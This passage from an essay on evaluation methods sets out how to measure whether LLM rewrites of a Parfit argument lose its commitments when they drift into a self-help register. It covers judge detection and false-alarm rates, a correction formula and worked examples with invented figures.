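2. List the commitments before seeing any output. Two people who know the field should each make a list from the source and then settle their differences. Someone who has just read a fluent rewrite may list only what the rewrite contains. The list also gives a judge something definite to look for when a claim is missing.

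3. Sample repeatedly. If a model drifts into self-help 10% of the time, ten outputs have a 35% chance of including no example at all, while thirty have a 4% chance. Judges need repeating too. When the models in *Style over Substance?* reviewed the same papers ten times, the standard deviation of a paper's score was 0.48 points on a ten-point scale for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

4. Score register and genre blind to content. The scorers shouldn't see the source or the list of commitments. For long outputs they could use multidimensional analysis or the classifier behind *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, which gives a certainty for each register label. Nieth and colleagues treat grammatical counts as stable only from about 400 tokens, so human readers would have to score anything as short as the Parfit passages. Either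 way, the score should leave out confident tone and words such as "may" and "if". These belong to the commitments, and counting them twice would create a link between register and lost meaning that might not exist.

5. Score each commitment beside its source sentence, as kept, changed or missing, and list anything the rewrite adds. Belem and colleagues found that a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, gave typical pairs of original and altered sentences the same certainty score when it saw one sentence at a time. When it saw both together, it identified the direction of the change in 52 of 100 weakened findings and 69 of 100 strengthened ones. A larger model that reasoned before answering managed 99 and 91. The judge should also see each pair in both orders, without being told which text is the original.

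6. Plant known errors to test the judge. Evaluators can take faithful rewrites in each register and introduce the kinds of change already listed for Parfit's claim, such as dropping a condition. They then record how many the judge catches.

7. Include faithful plain-language rewrites to catch false alarms. A judge that rejects everything informal would find every planted error in a self-help text, so a high detection rate means little alone. Even the larger model in Belem and colleagues' test had trouble when nothing had changed. On 25 of 100 pairs with equal certainty, its answer depended on which sentence came first.

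8. Add a human baseline. People who understand the source should write from the same brief, and the scorers shouldn't know which texts are theirs. The journalists whose sentences Belem and colleagues used for comparison had been writing for their own readers and editors, so that comparison wasn't a controlled one. If a model loses 12% of an author's commitments, it matters whether a careful person would lose 3% or 15%.

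9. Match length. Ask for the same length in each register and check that the model complied, since 16 of Kaliutau's 80 rewrites missed a target of within 15% of the original. A second set should have no limit, because plain wording can need more room. Evaluators shouldn't match lengths by cutting texts off, as Nieth and colleagues did. That is harmless when counting pronouns, but it could delete a reservation in the last sentence, which is where Parfit's appears in the compressed passage.

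### When the judge makes more mistakes in one register

Planted errors and faithful rewrites together give two numbers for each register. The detection rate is the share of lost commitments that the judge reports as lost. The false-alarm rate is the share of preserved commitments that it wrongly reports as lost. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out how errors like these distort the share of answers that a judge marks as correct. Applied to lost commitments, the formula is

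> reported loss = true loss × detection rate + (1 − true loss) × false-alarm rate

Suppose the true loss is 12% in scholarly rewrites and 30% in self-help, and the false-alarm rate is 5% in both. If the judge detects 90% of losses in scholarly prose but only 60% in self-help, it will report

> scholarly: 0.12 × 0.90 + 0.88 × 0.05 = 15.2%
>
> self-help: 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 21.5%

The true gap is 18 points, but the measured gap is only about 6. A less reliable judge could reverse it. In the Semantic Audit, DeepSeek caught 84% of the planted changes in otherwise unaltered passages but only 22% in reworded ones. If a judge caught only 22% of the losses in self-help, the reported loss would be 10.1%, and self-help would look more faithful than scholarly prose.

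The formula can be turned round to recover the true figure:

> true loss = (reported loss − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, with the judge's error rates estimated from human-labelled examples. For self-help in the first example, the correction gives (0.215 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05) = 30%, the correct rate.

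The labelled examples have to come from the same register as the texts being scored. Using the scholarly detection rate for the self-help texts would give 19.4% instead of 30%. Fiedler found a similar problem when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. The judges graded one model's answers much more reliably than the other's, and correcting the scores without accounting for that difference identified the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence.

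No correction can make a very poor judge reliable. If the judge has a detection rate of 22% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the formula divides by the difference, 0.17, so an error of one point in the reported loss becomes an error of about six points in the corrected result.

### Scoring the rewrites of Parfit's argument

The plain and self-help rewrites of the compressed Parfit passage show what the two kinds of score look like. These are the commitments:

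| Commitment | Plain rewrite | Self-help rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| The condition | Kept: "Suppose the reason to care" | Missing |
| The degrees | Kept: "You share more of these" | Changed: "a stranger" |
| "May" | Kept: "it might make sense" | Changed: "Stop letting tomorrow steal your joy" |
| "Other things equal" | Kept: "if nothing else makes a difference" | Missing |
| "Somewhat less" | Kept: "a bit less" | Changed: cross the worry out |
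| The reservation about imprudence | Kept: "it could still be wrong" | Missing |

The self-help version also adds two things, a daily exercise and the claim that the reader deserves to live now.

Evaluators should decide in advance whether a plain version may include explanations that are missing from the passage it rewrites. The plain version here mentions memories, plans and character, and the fact that we share more of these with ourselves next week than with ourselves in old age. A strict judge might report this as an addition because it is in Parfit's fuller argument but not in the compressed passage. However, a reader who doesn't know the word "connectedness" needs some explanation of it, so the sensible rule is to allow explanations that the longer source supports.

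Genre is easier to score. Excluding confident tone, self-help has five marks. The plain rewrite has only one of them, direct address, while the self-help rewrite has all five.

These two examples might suggest that the scores always move together. An evaluation therefore also needs texts in which they come apart, such as this one, written for illustration:

> Do you lie awake worrying about old age? Psychological connectedness (the memories, plans and traits you share with your later self) comes in degrees. If your reasons to care about your own future rest on it, then it may be rational, other things equal, to care somewhat less about the distant years. Great imprudence may still be wrong. Tonight, write down one plan you hope to keep. You're doing better than you think.

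The passage is awkwardly written but useful as a test, because a judge that reports lost commitments in it is reacting to the style. The journal-style sentence "Rational agents discount the welfare of their distant future selves" tests for the opposite mistake, which is to miss lost commitments because the style is academic.

| Version | Marks of self-help (out of 5) | Commitments kept (out of 6) | Additions |
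|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rewrite | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Self-help rewrite | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-help wording around the full argument | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Journal-style sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third version keeps everything Parfit says but adds advice he doesn't give. The steps and encouragement typical of self-help are themselves new claims or instructions, so including them almost always adds to the original. An evaluation that counted only lost commitments would give this version a perfect score.

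### How much meaning the drift costs

To estimate how much meaning genre collapse destroys, an evaluation must measure how much more meaning a self-help rewrite loses than a scholarly one, and how often a model drifts into self-help without being asked. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose researchers collect 200 arguments with six commitments each. They ask a model for scholarly summaries of 100 arguments chosen at random and self-help versions of the other 100, all of the same length, so each group starts with 600 commitments. After correction for the judge's errors, the scholarly summaries have lost 72 commitments (12%) and the self-help versions have lost 180 (30%), so the self-help register raises the loss rate by 18 percentage points.

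The coin flip matters because a model left to itself might drift mainly when an argument concerns everyday life or is loosely written. Such arguments might lose more commitments in any register. If the researchers only compared outputs that drifted with those that didn't, they could mistake a difference between arguments for an effect of register.

Both figures need to come from rewrites because the original keeps all its commitments by definition. Comparing the self-help versions with the originals would attribute all 30 lost points to self-help, although 12 would have been lost anyway. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, faced a similar problem when measuring which features reward models score highly. A model told to change only a text's sentiment also tended to correct its typos. They therefore rewrote each text again to restore its original sentiment and compared the two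 rewrites, so that typos were corrected in both. Rewriting twice wouldn't work for commitments, since a second rewrite can't restore a "may" that the first deleted. Two separate rewrites of the same kind of source work better.

Next, the researchers give the model an open brief such as "explain this", and 10% of its outputs turn out to be self-help. If the rest lose as much as scholarly summaries do, the overall loss is

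> 0.90 × 12% + 0.10 × 30% = 13.8%

Without drift, the loss would have been 12%, so drift adds 1.8 points overall (10% of 18). Most of the loss in this example is unrelated to self-help, and a developer who wanted more faithful summaries would do better to work on the 12% first. But all of the loss from drift falls on one reader in ten, who loses about one more commitment out of six.

The 10% would be uncertain too. If it came from 10 outputs in 100, the true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 18%, and the resulting loss between 0.9 and 3.2 points.

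The calculation assumes that unrequested drift into self-help loses the same share of commitments as requested self-help, but the true share could be lower or higher. A model that drifts may add only a lesson and an encouraging last line, and so lose less than one told to write self-help. If drifted outputs lost 20% of their commitments, drift would account for a loss of 0.8 points. A model may also drift because it has misunderstood a difficult argument, and then it could lose more than usual. If drifted outputs lost 50%, drift would account for a loss of 3.8 points.

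Researchers could check this assumption by scoring the drifted outputs, then asking the model for scholarly and self-help versions of the same arguments and comparing the scores. If the drifted outputs had lost about as much meaning as the requested self-help versions, the 18-point estimate would be reasonable for those arguments.
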